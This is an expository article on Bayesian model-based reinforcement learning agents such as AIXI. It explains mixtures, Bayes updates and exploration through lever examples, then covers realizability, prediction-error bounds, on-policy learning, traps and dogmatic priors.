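# Bayesian agents that learn a model of their environment and plan with it, and what happens when no model they hold is true

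## What is an agent that learns a model and plans with it?

A model-based Bayesian agent is a decision-making system that starts out not knowing how its environment works and holds a list of candidate models. Each model is a complete rule for how the environment would respond to anything the agent might do. The agent gives every model a weight, updates the weights by Bayes' rule as observations arrive, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward, averaged over the models by weight. The idea belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies systems that learn by trial and error to act for a numerical reward, and it has older roots in control engineering. In its most general form, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, the list covers every environment that a computer program could simulate. Most proofs that such an agent does well require the list to include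 a true model of its environment, and it is far from obvious that a real agent could meet that condition.

### Histories, environments and mixtures

The standard formal picture, which Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, sets out in detail, divides time into steps. At step $t$ the agent takes an action $a_t$ and receives a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$. For a robot, in Leike's example, the actions are motor movements and network messages, the observations are camera and sensor data, and the reward is a number from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached its goal. The history is everything that has happened so far:

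$$h_{<t} = a_1 e_1\, a_2 e_2 \dots a_{t-1} e_{t-1}$$

A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a_t \mid h_{<t})$ of each action after each history. An environment $\nu$ gives the probability $\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t} a_t)$ of each percept after each history and action. An environment may be complex, and early mistakes may have lasting effects, since the percept at step one thousand can depend on what the agent did at step one.

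The value of a policy is the total reward it would collect on average, from now until a final step $m$, if $\nu$ were the environment:

$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\left[\, r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_m \mid h_{<t} \,\right]$$

(Theorists who want no final step multiply later rewards by a shrinking discount factor, so that the sum stays finite.) If the agent knew the environment, only computation would stand between it and the best policy. It does not know it, so it needs a model class $\mathcal{M}$, the set of candidate environments, and a prior, a positive weight $w(\nu)$ for each candidate, with all the weights adding up to 1. After some history the weights have changed to $w(\nu \mid h_{<t})$, the posterior. The agent's forecast of the next percept is the Bayes mixture, which theorists write as $\xi$:

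$$\xi(e_t \mid h_{<t} a_t) = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w(\nu \mid h_{<t})\, \nu(e_t \mid h_{<t} a_t)$$

In words: take each model's forecast and average them, using the current weights. When the percept arrives, Bayes' rule updates every weight:

$$w(\nu \mid h_{<t} a_t e_t) = w(\nu \mid h_{<t}) \cdot \frac{\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t} a_t)}{\xi(e_t \mid h_{<t} a_t)}$$

A model's weight doubles if the model gave the percept twice the probability that the mixture gave it, and falls to zero permanently if the model gave the percept zero probability.

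The mixture is itself an environment: it gives a probability for every percept after every history and action. So the agent can swap a problem it cannot solve, doing well in an unknown world, for one that is at least well defined, doing well in $\xi$. The Bayes-optimal policy $\pi^*_\xi$ is the one with the highest value there:

$$\pi^*_\xi = \arg\max_\pi V^{\pi}_{\xi}$$

### One turn of the cycle

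*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) demonstrates this procedure in a browser. The agent walks through a maze on a ten-by-ten grid. One tile contains a hidden dispenser that gives a reward with probability 0.75 whenever the agent stands there. The model class contains one model for each place the dispenser could be.

For each course of action, the agent works out what every model predicts and averages the results using the models' weights, so a path through tiles with more weight has a higher expected payout. It takes the first step of the best course and observes whether it gets a payout. If it doesn't, the weight on its current tile falls to a quarter of what it was relative to the rest, because the model that puts the dispenser there gave that outcome a probability of 0.25 and every other model gave it 1. As the agent keeps finding no payout, weight shifts from tiles it has visited to tiles it has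 not. After each update, the agent plans again with the new weights.

In principle, replanning doesn't change what a Bayes-optimal agent does. Its policy already specifies an action for every possible history, and Leike points out that reaching a history does not alter the action planned for it. Practical agents replan because they cannot look far enough ahead to plan everything at the start. In one of Aslanides's demonstrations, the agent looked only six steps ahead.

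### Two levers

A problem small enough to solve by hand shows the most important property of this scheme. An agent has ten pulls to divide between two levers. Lever A gives a reward of 0.6 on every pull. Lever B gives either 1 on every pull or 0 on every pull. The agent has one model for each possibility and starts by giving each a weight of ½.

| Policy | Total if B pays 1 | Total if B pays 0 | Average |
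|---|---|---|---|
| Always pull A | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Always pull B | 10.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 |
| Pull B once, then keep the better lever | 10.0 | 5.4 | 7.7 |

On the first pull, B's average payoff is 0.5 and A's is 0.6, so an agent that compared only the next payoffs would pull A. Since A's payoff is the same under both models, the weights would stay at ½ each. The agent would then face the same comparison on every pull and choose A all ten times.

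The Bayes-optimal agent pulls B first, without any special instruction to explore, because it plans with the mixture. Within each model, earlier pulls of B don't affect later ones, whereas in the mixture the first pull of B predicts all the others. The probability that B yields 1 twice in a row is ½, while independent pulls at even odds would give ¼. The agent's plan therefore takes into account that the first pull will give it information it can act on. That pull has an expected reward 0.1 lower than a pull of A. For each of the nine remaining pulls, the agent expects 0.8 instead of 0.6, because with probability ½ it stays with B and earns 1, and otherwise it switches to A for 0.6. The gain over those nine pulls is 1.8, so the net value of the experiment is 1.7.

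The same arithmetic determines when the agent should try B. With one pull left, it should take A, because it would have no later pull in which to use what it learned from B. With two left, trying B first gives a higher expected total reward, 1.3 compared with 1.2. If trying B is worthwhile, the agent should do it immediately, because each round of delay lowers the expected total reward by 0.2.

Economists and decision theorists call this quantity the value of information. Reinforcement learning researchers reached the same point by studying algorithms. *Complexity of stochastic branch and bound methods for belief tree search* (2009) credits the computer scientist Michael Duff with the observation that an optimal choice must explicitly count future changes in belief. Leike notes in his thesis that the Bayes-optimal policy explores when doing so raises expected reward under the mixture, though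 he often treats the policy as a strategy for exploiting what the agent already knows. He also gives an inequality showing that the best value in the mixture never exceeds the average of the best values in the separate models. In the lever example, an agent that learned in advance which kind of lever B was would average 8.0, which is 0.3 more than a perfect planner can average without that knowledge.

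How much the agent explores depends on its models. Aslanides also ran his maze agent with a second model class, in which each tile might hold a dispenser independently of the others. Finding a dispenser carried no information about the remaining tiles, so the agent kept searching after it had found the only one. It earned less on average than the agent whose models allowed for just one dispenser.

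### Learning without a model

When Leike wrote, most reinforcement learning algorithms in practical use were model-free. They learned a policy directly, or learned estimates of how much reward each action leads to, without predicting what the environment would do. In the lever example, a model-free learner might keep a running average of the payoffs from each lever and pull the lever with the higher average. If it begins with A, its estimate for A settles at 0.6. Its estimate for B stays at the value the programmer set, and if that is below 0.6, the learner never pulls B.

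Programmers therefore add a separate rule, typically a small probability of acting at random. This is often enough. The deep Q-network of 2015, a model-free system that learned Atari games from pixels, reached about three-quarters of a human tester's performance on 29 of 49 games. It scored nothing in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player must get past several obstacles to reach a key before earning any reward, and random moves almost never get that far. According to Leike, model-based methods tend to need less data but more computation than model-free ones.

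An agent can behave well in general environments without a model of them. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes an idealised agent that keeps a Bayes mixture over predictors of its own future reward, and neither simulates the environment nor plans. Kim and Lee prove that, with suitable settings, the agent's value eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best possible, provided that the true predictor is in its class. According to them, every earlier agent with an optimality guarantee in this general setting was model-based. But at every step their agent also picks a random action with a fixed probability $\tau$, so it tries lever B by chance, whereas the Bayesian planner decides to try it based on its beliefs.

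### From adaptive control to AIXI

The planning idea is older than reinforcement learning as a field. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) traces it to work on dual control, which A. A. Feldbaum began in 1961. In dual control, the controller of a machine that is not fully understood must use the same signals to steer it and to learn how it responds. *Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014) cites a 1967 treatment by Martin and the work of Duff, whose 2002 thesis, *Optimal Learning*, is the usual reference for the modern form.

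Duff's setting is the Markov decision process, an environment in which the latest observation, the state, contains everything relevant to what happens next. The agent knows the possible states but not the probabilities of moving between them. The trick is to add the agent's belief $b$ to the state $s$ and treat the pair as the state of a larger problem, the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. The value of a pair then obeys an equation that *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives in essentially this form:

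$$V^*(s,b) = \max_{a} \Big( R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,b,a)\, V^*(s',b') \Big)$$

Here $R$ is the immediate reward, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $b'$ is the belief that Bayes' rule produces after the agent sees the move from $s$ to $s'$. The equation accounts for the value of learning through $b'$. If it used $b$ instead, the agent would plan as though it would never learn anything, and it would not pull lever B.

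Everything in the larger problem is known, so a planner could in principle solve it exactly. But the number of possible futures grows exponentially with the number of steps. Two actions and two possible percepts per step give more than a million distinct ten-step histories, so the exact equation is intractable for all but tiny cases.

Duff's agent still needs a designer to list the states. Hutter removed that requirement with AIXI, which he proposed in 2000 and developed in a 2005 book. AIXI's models are all the environments that a computer program could generate, and the full history takes the place of the state. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) motivates this step with a thought experiment in which unlimited computing power makes perfect chess trivial but not driving a car, because nobody can write down the environment the driver has to plan in.

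A class that large needs a prior, and Hutter took his from Ray Solomonoff's 1964 work on prediction. The Solomonoff prior gives an environment $\nu$ a weight of roughly $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Each additional bit halves the weight, so an environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer starts with about a thousandth as much. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) connects the prior with Epicurus's teaching that one should keep every hypothesis consistent with the evidence and with William of Ockham's preference for the simplest.

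AIXI is the Bayes-optimal policy for this class and this prior. Hutter likes to write it in one line:

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{e_t} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \big[\, r_t + \dots + r_m \,\big] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m}) \,=\, e_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. $U$ is a universal Turing machine, a computer that can run any program; $q$ is a program that takes the agent's actions as input and prints percepts; $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. The last sum adds up the weight of every program that prints exactly the percepts $e_1$ to $e_m$. The percepts up to step $t-1$ have already happened, so any program that doesn't print them contributes nothing, which has the same effect as updating by Bayes' rule. The percepts from $t$ onward are hypothetical, and the square bracket contains the reward they would bring. To its left, sums and maxima alternate because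 the agent will choose each later action after seeing the percepts before it. Each sum averages over what the environment might do, and each maximum picks the best response. The lever example uses the same calculation with two programs and ten steps.

Leike found that this formula does not quite maximise expected reward, because when a program stops printing part-way through, the formula ignores any reward the program delivered before it stopped. A definition that works forward one step at a time, like Duff's equation, fixes this, and Leike regards the correction as minor.

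### Why nobody can run AIXI, and why theorists use it

The last sum in the formula runs over infinitely many programs, and no general procedure can determine whether a given program will eventually print the required percepts or run forever without printing them. This is a version of Turing's halting problem. A weaker requirement is a method that keeps revising its answer and settles on AIXI's action after some unknown but finite time. Hutter described AIXI in 2003 as computable in this asymptotic sense, but Leike later proved that it is not, because when two actions look equally good at every precision reached so far, further computing may never show whether one is slightly better. An agent that accepts any action within a small margin of the best doesn't need to know this, and Leike shows that a method that keeps revising its answer can eventually settle on such an action.

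Hutter's own remedy was AIXI*tl*, which considers only programs of at most $l$ bits that run for at most $t$ steps per cycle. Its computing time is of the order $t \cdot 2^l$, which is finite but far too long to be practical. Leike adds that it relies on an automated search for proofs and does not converge to AIXI as $t$ and $l$ grow. Rougher approximations can be run, and Hutter reports that one published in 2011 learned noughts and crosses, a version of Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. Neural networks soon easily outperformed such systems. Leike concludes that AIXI is useful as a description of a very capable agent that leaves out the engineering, but should not be used as a blueprint for building one.

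*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-authored by Hutter, uses AIXI as an upper bound. No agent earns more reward than AIXI on average over all computable environments, weighted by the Solomonoff prior. Some other agent may still do better in any particular environment, and the average depends on the choice of $U$, which determines which programs are short. The report compares the theory to thermodynamics, which sets limits on engines but doesn't explain how to build a modern one.

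AIXI's unlimited computing power makes it useful for studying learning and planning. A real system that behaves badly may have had too little time to search or too little memory for its models. AIXI has neither limit, so its failures must come from its prior, its model class, or the assumption that an agent is not part of the world it models.

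## What does it mean for the models to include the true environment, and what follows?

The agent with two levers had two models of lever B, one in which B always gives a reward of 1 and one in which it always gives 0, and one of them was certain to be right. Suppose instead that B alternates between 1 and 0. The agent pulls B, receives 1, and rules out the model in which B always gives 0. It pulls again and receives 0, which its remaining model had given zero probability. Bayes' rule now requires dividing zero by zero, so the agent has no beliefs left to plan with. This happens even though its arithmetic and planning were correct, because neither of its models described the true lever.

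Realizability is the assumption that the true environment, $\mu$, is in the agent's model class. If the class is countable (finite, or infinite with models that can be numbered 1, 2, 3, and so on), this means that $\mu$ is one of the models and has a positive prior weight, $w(\mu) > 0$, however small. Game theorists call this positive weight a "grain of truth", usually when the environment contains other players. If no model in the class is the true environment, the agent's prior is misspecified.

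A continuous class of models needs a different condition. If a prior spreads its weight evenly over all possible biases of a coin from 0 to 1, it gives zero weight to a bias of exactly 0.7, as it does to every other single number. The first definition would therefore make every coin a case of misspecification. The agent instead needs positive weight on every neighbourhood of the truth. If the true bias is 0.7, this means every interval around 0.7, however narrow. For more complicated processes, statisticians usually measure closeness by KL divergence. The models within any chosen small divergence of the truth must then have positive total weight.

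Misspecification does not always do much harm. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, describes an agent that assumes a coin has a fixed bias and initially considers all biases equally likely. After $k$ heads in $n$ flips, it gives heads a probability of $(k+1)/(n+2)$ (Laplace's rule of succession). If the flips strictly alternate between heads and tails, no bias describes them, and the forecast settles at ½. This is a poor forecast of a perfectly predictable sequence, but no fixed bias would do better. Gelb's other sequence comes in blocks that double in length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. After fifteen flips, the agent has seen five heads and ten tails, so it gives tails a probability of 11/17, about 0.65. The next sixteen flips are all heads. The agent likewise favors the wrong side at the end of every block and takes longer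 to correct itself each time, so its forecasts never settle.

### What makes a model true

Here, a model is true if it gives every percept the same probability as the real environment does, after every history and every action. How the model computes those probabilities doesn't matter. A program that simulates atoms and one that looks up numbers in a huge table are the same environment if they give the same probabilities everywhere. A true model can still leave the agent uncertain. For example, a model that gives each face of a fair die a probability of 1/6 is true, although the agent can't use it to predict which face will come up.

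A true model has to cover everything the agent will ever observe, and the laws of physics alone don't do that. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher who works on the theory of learning, explained why in a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. A theory of quantum fields doesn't specify what someone will see after turning their head two degrees to the right. The agent's model also needs rules that translate from the fields to the agent's sensors, and Kosoy thinks these rules are far more complex than the physics. The Solomonoff prior favours short programs, so it would give the true model very little weight.

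The probabilities must also be right after histories that haven't happened yet. In one of Kosoy's thought experiments, someone throws a towel over an AI's camera. In one false model, ordinary physics holds until every pixel goes black, and then some constant of nature changes. This model agrees with the true one on every percept until the towel lands. The Solomonoff prior gives it only a little less weight than the true model, because "all pixels are black" is a short condition to write into a program.

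It is also not enough for a model to be right about part of the agent's experience. Kosoy and Filan discuss an agent that sees one bit per day and has a correct hypothesis about the even days but not the odd ones. According to Kosoy, the odd days then prevent the agent from learning the truth about the even days. Whether this happens depends on how the models combine their predictions for even and odd days. If every model gives the odd bits the same probabilities, those probabilities cancel out of Bayes' rule, and the agent can still learn the truth about the even days. But if one model is right about even days and badly wrong about odd days, it can end up with a lower posterior probability than a model that is mediocre about both.

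In their 1994 textbook *Bayesian Theory*, José Bernardo and Adrian Smith call a problem M-closed if one of the models on the list is true but the statistician doesn't know which. A problem is M-open if the statistician doesn't believe that any model on the list is true and has no full description of the process to compare the models with. In an intermediate case, the statistician has such a description but prefers to work with simpler models. Much applied statistics is M-open. For example, someone who fits a straight line to house prices rarely thinks that a straight line generates them. In an M-closed problem, a weight of 0.9 is the agent's probability that the model is the true environment. The weight can't mean this in an M-open problem, because the agent's designer already knows that every model on the list is false.

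### Why every class leaves something out

The obvious way to make the models more likely to include the true environment is to add more of them. Leike considers realizability, the assumption that the true environment is included, rather weak if the class contains every computable environment. He notes that current theories of quantum mechanics and general relativity are computable, and that a physical system of finite volume and energy can hold only a finite amount of information. In *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, Hutter likewise holds that the assumption is not a serious constraint if the class is large enough.

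However, no class can cover every possibility and still allow learning. Suppose an agent gives equal weight to all $2^n$ sequences of $n$ bits. After it has seen the first $n-1$ bits, two sequences remain, one ending in 0 and one ending in 1, with equal weight. The agent therefore gives probability ½ to each value of the next bit, and it learns nothing about that bit from the earlier ones. Learning theorists have proved many results of this kind, called no-free-lunch theorems. Gelb cites them to argue that an agent must start with a class smaller than the set of all possible hypotheses.

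Giving the sequences unequal weights lets the agent learn, but anyone who knows the agent's forecasts can still construct a sequence that it predicts badly. Leike describes a method that works against any predictor of bits, which he credits to a 2006 paper by Shane Legg. Each bit in the sequence is whichever one the predictor considers less likely after seeing the earlier bits, with ties going to 1. The predictor therefore gives each bit a probability of at most ½, and the first $n$ bits together a probability of at most $2^{-n}$. Someone who knew the method would forecast every bit correctly.

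This sequence cannot be one of the predictor's models. A Bayes mixture that included the sequence with weight $w > 0$ would give its first $n$ bits a probability of at least $w$ for every $n$. But the predictor gives those bits a probability of at most $2^{-n}$, which eventually falls below any fixed $w$.

The Solomonoff prior escapes this construction only because it is uncomputable. To generate the sequence, a program would have to calculate the prior's forecasts, which no program can do, so the sequence falls outside the class of computable environments that the prior is meant to cover. But if an agent runs on an actual computer, a program can generate the corresponding sequence with little more computation than the agent's own forecasts take.

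### Are Bayesian agents certain that the world is simple?

To calculate its mixture, an agent has to calculate what its models predict, so it can't use a model that takes more computation than the agent performs. Gelb calls this limit irreflexivity and quotes Kosoy on the consequence: "Bayesian agents have a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity." The agent gives this belief probability 1 because it is true in all its models. Bayes' rule cannot lower a probability of 1, so no observation can change the belief. Kosoy adds that the belief is false, and that an agent certain of something false is likely to run into problems.

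Leike and Kosoy are talking about different agents. Leike sets aside all limits on computation, and an agent without those limits can use the class of "every computable environment". Kosoy's criticism is about agents that somebody could build. The real world contains their hardware and much else, so it seems very unlikely that any model they could run would be exactly right.

A reader who commented on Gelb's post doubted that complex hypotheses are what makes learning hard. The reader imagined a learner that must identify a function that assigns a number to every graph, a graph being a set of points with links between some of them. There are only two possible functions. The first gives the size of the graph's largest clique, a group of points that are all linked to each other, and the second gives the size of the largest group with no links at all. Nobody knows an efficient way to compute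 either for large graphs, so the learner cannot simulate its own hypotheses. But it can ask for the function's value on any graph, and it needs only one question, about a graph of $n$ points in which every pair is linked. The answer is $n$ for the first function and 1 for the second. The reader concluded that the difficulty of learning must depend on the complexity of the whole class of hypotheses, since the complexity of each one made no difference here.

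The respondent accepted the example but denied that it mattered much, arguing that outside contrived cases, a class that an agent can feasibly learn rarely contains hypotheses that it can't feasibly evaluate. Designers use learning algorithms because they don't know much of what the agent needs to know, and because writing in the rest by hand would be too much work. So they need a broad class that assumes little. The respondent found it extremely implausible that such a class could be possible to specify, feasible to learn, and also contain an exact description of the universe.

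The reply seems right about agents that plan. The learner in the reader's example identifies the true function but still can't calculate its value on the next large graph. A planning agent needs such values because it chooses actions by comparing what its models predict, so it could identify the true model and still be unable to use it. The example does show that irreflexivity is a limit on what an agent can calculate, and that an agent might learn useful things about a process it can't simulate.

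### A budget for prediction errors

If realizability does hold, a short argument gives a strong guarantee. Let $\mu(e_{1:n} \mid a_{1:n})$ be the probability that the true environment gives to the first $n$ percepts when the agent takes the actions $a_1$ to $a_n$. It is the product of the probabilities at the single steps. The mixture's probability for the same percepts is a sum over all models, weighted by the prior. No term in it is negative, so it is at least as large as the true environment's own term:

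$$\xi(e_{1:n} \mid a_{1:n}) \;\ge\; w(\mu)\, \mu(e_{1:n} \mid a_{1:n})$$

Hutter remarks that nearly all of his results require nothing beyond this inequality. Rearranging it and taking logarithms gives

$$\ln \frac{\mu(e_{1:n} \mid a_{1:n})}{\xi(e_{1:n} \mid a_{1:n})} \;\le\; \ln \frac{1}{w(\mu)}$$

Both probabilities on the left are products over the steps, so the logarithm of their ratio is a sum with one term per step. When the percepts come from $\mu$, the average value of the term for step $t$ is the KL divergence between the true forecast and the mixture's forecast at that step:

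$$d_t = \sum_{e_t} \mu(e_t \mid h_{<t} a_t)\, \ln \frac{\mu(e_t \mid h_{<t} a_t)}{\xi(e_t \mid h_{<t} a_t)}$$

This is zero if the two forecasts agree and positive if they differ. Averaging the whole inequality over the percepts that $\mu$ might produce gives the result:

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\left[\, d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_n \,\right] \;\le\; \ln \frac{1}{w(\mu)}$$

The bound does not depend on the number of steps. An agent whose prior weight on the true environment was $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million, has an expected total error over all time of at most $20 \ln 2 \approx 13.9$ nats (the unit for natural logarithms), or 20 bits.

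The weight of the true model explains this result. At each step Bayes' rule multiplies that weight by $\mu$'s probability for the percept and divides it by the mixture's, so the logarithm of the weight rises by $d_t$ on average. The logarithm starts at $\ln w(\mu)$ and can never exceed $\ln 1 = 0$, so its expected total rise is at most $\ln(1/w(\mu))$. In a deterministic environment, the true model gives each percept that occurs a probability of 1, so its weight never falls. Whenever the mixture gives the actual percept a probability of ½ or less, the true model's weight at least doubles. If the weight starts at $2^{-20}$, this can happen at most twenty times, however long the agent runs.

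In a random environment, errors vary in size. If the true probability of a reward is 0.9 and the mixture gives it 0.5, the step uses up 0.37 nats, and the bound allows about 37 such steps on average. If the mixture gives 0.8, the step uses up only 0.037 nats, and the bound allows nearly 380. Hutter also shows that the expected number of steps at which the forecast for a given percept is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $\ln(1/w(\mu))/\varepsilon^2$. For an error of 0.1 and a weight of $2^{-20}$, that limit is about 1,400 steps, however long the agent runs.

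In a random environment, a predictor that has to name the next percept will keep making mistakes even if it knows $\mu$. Leike bounds the expected number of extra mistakes from using the mixture instead. If the informed predictor expects to make $E$ mistakes and the total KL divergence is $D$, the extra number is at most $2D + 2\sqrt{2DE}$. With $D = 13.9$, the bound is roughly 360 extra mistakes when $E$ is a thousand, and about 10,600, or around 1%, when $E$ is a million. As $E$ grows, the share of mistakes due to not knowing the environment shrinks toward zero.

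The guarantee has two weaknesses even when its assumption holds. First, it limits the total error but not when the errors occur. A false model can match the true environment for a million steps and then diverge, and the agent may make its worst forecasts at that point. Second, the limit can be very large. Under the Solomonoff prior it is roughly $K(\mu)$ bits, the length of the shortest program for the true environment. If Kosoy is right that the rules translating physics into camera images are very long, the agent could make many errors without exceeding the limit.

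Hutter shows that the inequality can hold even when $\mu$ is not in the class. It holds, for example, if a hidden coin toss at the start determines which of two models in the class the environment follows. It also holds if the total KL divergence of some model $\hat\mu$ from $\mu$ never exceeds a constant $c$. The bound is then $\ln(1/w(\hat\mu)) + c$. If $c$ is allowed to grow with time, the same formula compares the mixture with the best model in a class where none is true.

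For continuous classes, the bound on expected total error grows slowly with the number of predictions. For a coin with an unknown bias and an even prior, the mixture gives each sequence with $k$ heads in $n$ flips a probability of $1/(n+1)$ divided by the number of such sequences. Under any single bias, those sequences are equally likely, and their probabilities add up to at most 1. So the true bias never gives a sequence more than $n+1$ times the mixture's probability, and the expected total error after $n$ flips is at most $\ln(n+1)$. For a million flips that is 13.8 nats, almost the same as the lifetime bound for a single model with weight $2^{-20}$. Hutter reports that the growth is logarithmic for smooth classes in general, because predicting $n$ steps well requires knowing each parameter to an accuracy of about $1/\sqrt{n}$.

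### From the next percept to the whole future

The bound concerns forecasts one step ahead, but a planner has to compare the long-run consequences of its actions. In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem that covers the entire future. If every event with positive probability under the true process also has positive probability under the agent's beliefs, then with probability 1 the agent's beliefs and the true probabilities merge. This means that the largest disagreement between them about any future event shrinks to zero over time, even when events can involve infinitely many future steps.

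Realizability in a countable class meets the theorem's condition, because the mixture gives every event at least $w(\mu)$ times its true probability. Leike uses the philosophical puzzle about ravens to show how strong the conclusion is. An observer who has seen only finitely many ravens can never check that all ravens are black. But if the true process produces only black ravens and has positive weight in the prior, the probability the observer assigns to all ravens being black, including those not yet seen, approaches 1.

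An agent with a uniform prior over coin biases does not get this much. If the true bias is 0.7, the long-run share of heads is exactly 0.7 with probability 1. The agent assigns this event probability 0 however many flips it has seen, because its beliefs are always spread over an interval of biases. Its beliefs about the next flip, or the next hundred flips, do converge to the truth. Leike calls this weak merging and shows that it is enough for learning the value of a policy, provided that discounting keeps the agent from looking further and further ahead over time.

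Two results also limit how far anyone could improve on these conditions. Leike notes that Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1994 that, under a mild technical assumption, beliefs that merge with the truth in the strong sense must satisfy Blackwell and Dubins's condition. He also cites Daniil Ryabko's proof that if any predictor merges with every process in some set, then a Bayes mixture over countably many of those processes does too. In principle, then, an agent that wants accurate beliefs about its whole future gains nothing by giving up Bayesian mixtures, but it needs a model class that contains the truth or comes close enough.

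### Only on the path the agent takes

All these guarantees are on-policy, meaning that they average over histories that the agent's own policy produces. If the agent keeps following a policy $\pi$, the expected reward it calculates for $\pi$ converges to the true expected reward. In Leike's notation, $V^{\pi}_{\xi} - V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ goes to zero with probability 1. This holds for every policy, including very bad ones. But the agent may never learn the value of actions it doesn't take, and Leike points out that a policy it has rejected may be much better than it believes. Kosoy remarks in the interview with Filan that counterfactual predictions, about what would have followed from other actions, can never be falsified.

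For example, suppose the agent in the lever problem again has ten pulls and lever A still pays 0.6 each time, but the agent now begins with a weight of only 0.1 on the model in which lever B always pays 1, and 0.9 on the model in which B pays nothing. Trying B once and then keeping the better lever has an expected total of $0.1 \times 10 + 0.9 \times 5.4 = 5.86$, while pulling A every time brings 6.0, so the Bayes-optimal agent pulls A all ten times.

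Suppose B does pay 1. The true model was then in the class from the start, with a weight of 0.1. The agent correctly forecasts a payoff of 0.6 on each pull, so its total prediction error is zero. It expects 6.0 from its policy and receives 6.0, but pulling B every time would have earned 10.0. After the last pull, the agent still gives the true model a weight of 0.1.

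## Why can the agent fail even when the truth is among its models?

The agent with ten pulls never tried lever B because its weight on the model in which B pays 1 was only 0.1. If that weight is $p$, trying B first has an expected total of $10p + 5.4(1-p)$, which exceeds the 6 from lever A only if $p$ is above $0.6/4.6$, or about 0.13. An agent that starts at 0.14 therefore tries B and learns the truth about it on the first pull. One that starts at 0.12 never tries B, so its weight is still 0.12 at the end.

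More pulls lower the threshold. With $n$ pulls it is $0.6/(0.4n+0.6)$, so fourteen pulls would be enough for an agent that starts with a weight of 0.1. But even unlimited pulls may not help an agent that discounts future rewards. Suppose it runs forever and multiplies each reward by 0.9 for every step of delay. At every step, the next pull then counts for 1 and all later pulls together count for 9, as with ten undiscounted pulls. The threshold therefore stays at 0.13, and an agent with a weight of 0.1 pulls A forever.

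An agent can also stop exploring too early. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent with two actions and the same discount factor of 0.9. One action always gives a reward of ½. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or else it never gives a reward. The agent assigns "never" a weight of ½ and spreads the other half over the possible starting steps, with less weight on later ones. At the outset, trying the uncertain action once has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it, on a scale where 1 means the maximum reward at every step. But if an attempt fails at step 100, the weight on "never" is 102/103, and no further attempt is worth giving up a reward of ½. The agent then takes the ½ at every step, even if the other action starts to give 1 at step 101.

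### Traps

An agent that neglects lever B could still switch to it at any time, but some mistakes are permanent. Theorists call a situation a trap if the agent can never recover the lost reward. For example, there could be two environments, L and R, in which only the first action matters. In L, going left first brings a reward of 1 at every step, and going right first brings 0 at every step. In R, the rewards are swapped. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, call these two outcomes heaven and hell.

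A policy that goes left with probability $q$ has an expected average reward of $q$ in L and $1-q$ in R. The best policy for each environment earns 1 there. Every policy therefore permanently loses at least half of the possible reward in one of the two environments.

The agent predicts very well here. If it starts with a weight of ½ on each model, the first reward rules out the false one. Its total prediction error is $\ln 2$, about 0.69 nats. Every later forecast is exact, but the agent may receive a reward of 0 forever.

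An agent's regret is the reward it loses compared with the best policy for the true environment. Hutter pointed out in his 2005 book that no agent can keep its regret from growing in proportion to time in a class that contains both L and R. Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids this problem by assuming that environments are ergodic, meaning that the agent can always get from any state to any other. Cohen and colleagues object that this assumption is riskier than most simplifications. An algorithm designed for a world without traps may fail catastrophically in a world that has them, while one designed for the wrong kind of noise often fails only slightly.

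### A prior that enforces any policy

The lever agent had an unlucky prior. Leike and Hutter show how much damage a prior can do even when it gives positive weight to every computable environment. Take any computable policy $\pi$, however foolish, and a small number $\varepsilon$. Let $\xi$ be an ordinary Solomonoff mixture. Let $\nu$ be an environment that behaves exactly like $\xi$ while the agent's actions follow $\pi$, and gives a reward of 0 forever after the first departure from it. The dogmatic prior combines the two (the weights in such priors may add up to less than 1):

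$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

While the agent follows $\pi$, the two components give every percept the same probability, so Bayes' rule leaves their weights at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ for $\nu$ and $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ for $\xi$. If values are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a departure from $\pi$ earns nothing under $\nu$ and at most 1 under $\xi$, so its expected value is at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is less than $\varepsilon$. Following $\pi$ has the same expected value as it does under $\xi$ alone. The Bayes-optimal agent therefore sticks to $\pi$ for as long as that value is above $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it might depart from $\pi$ only once it expected $\pi$ to earn no more than 1% of the maximum.

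In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, the agent gets a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and the policy $\pi$ predicts every third bit correctly. With the dogmatic prior for $\pi$, AIXI predicts only a third of the bits correctly, which is worse than guessing by coin flip. It can get stuck in the same way on any lever that gives some reward.

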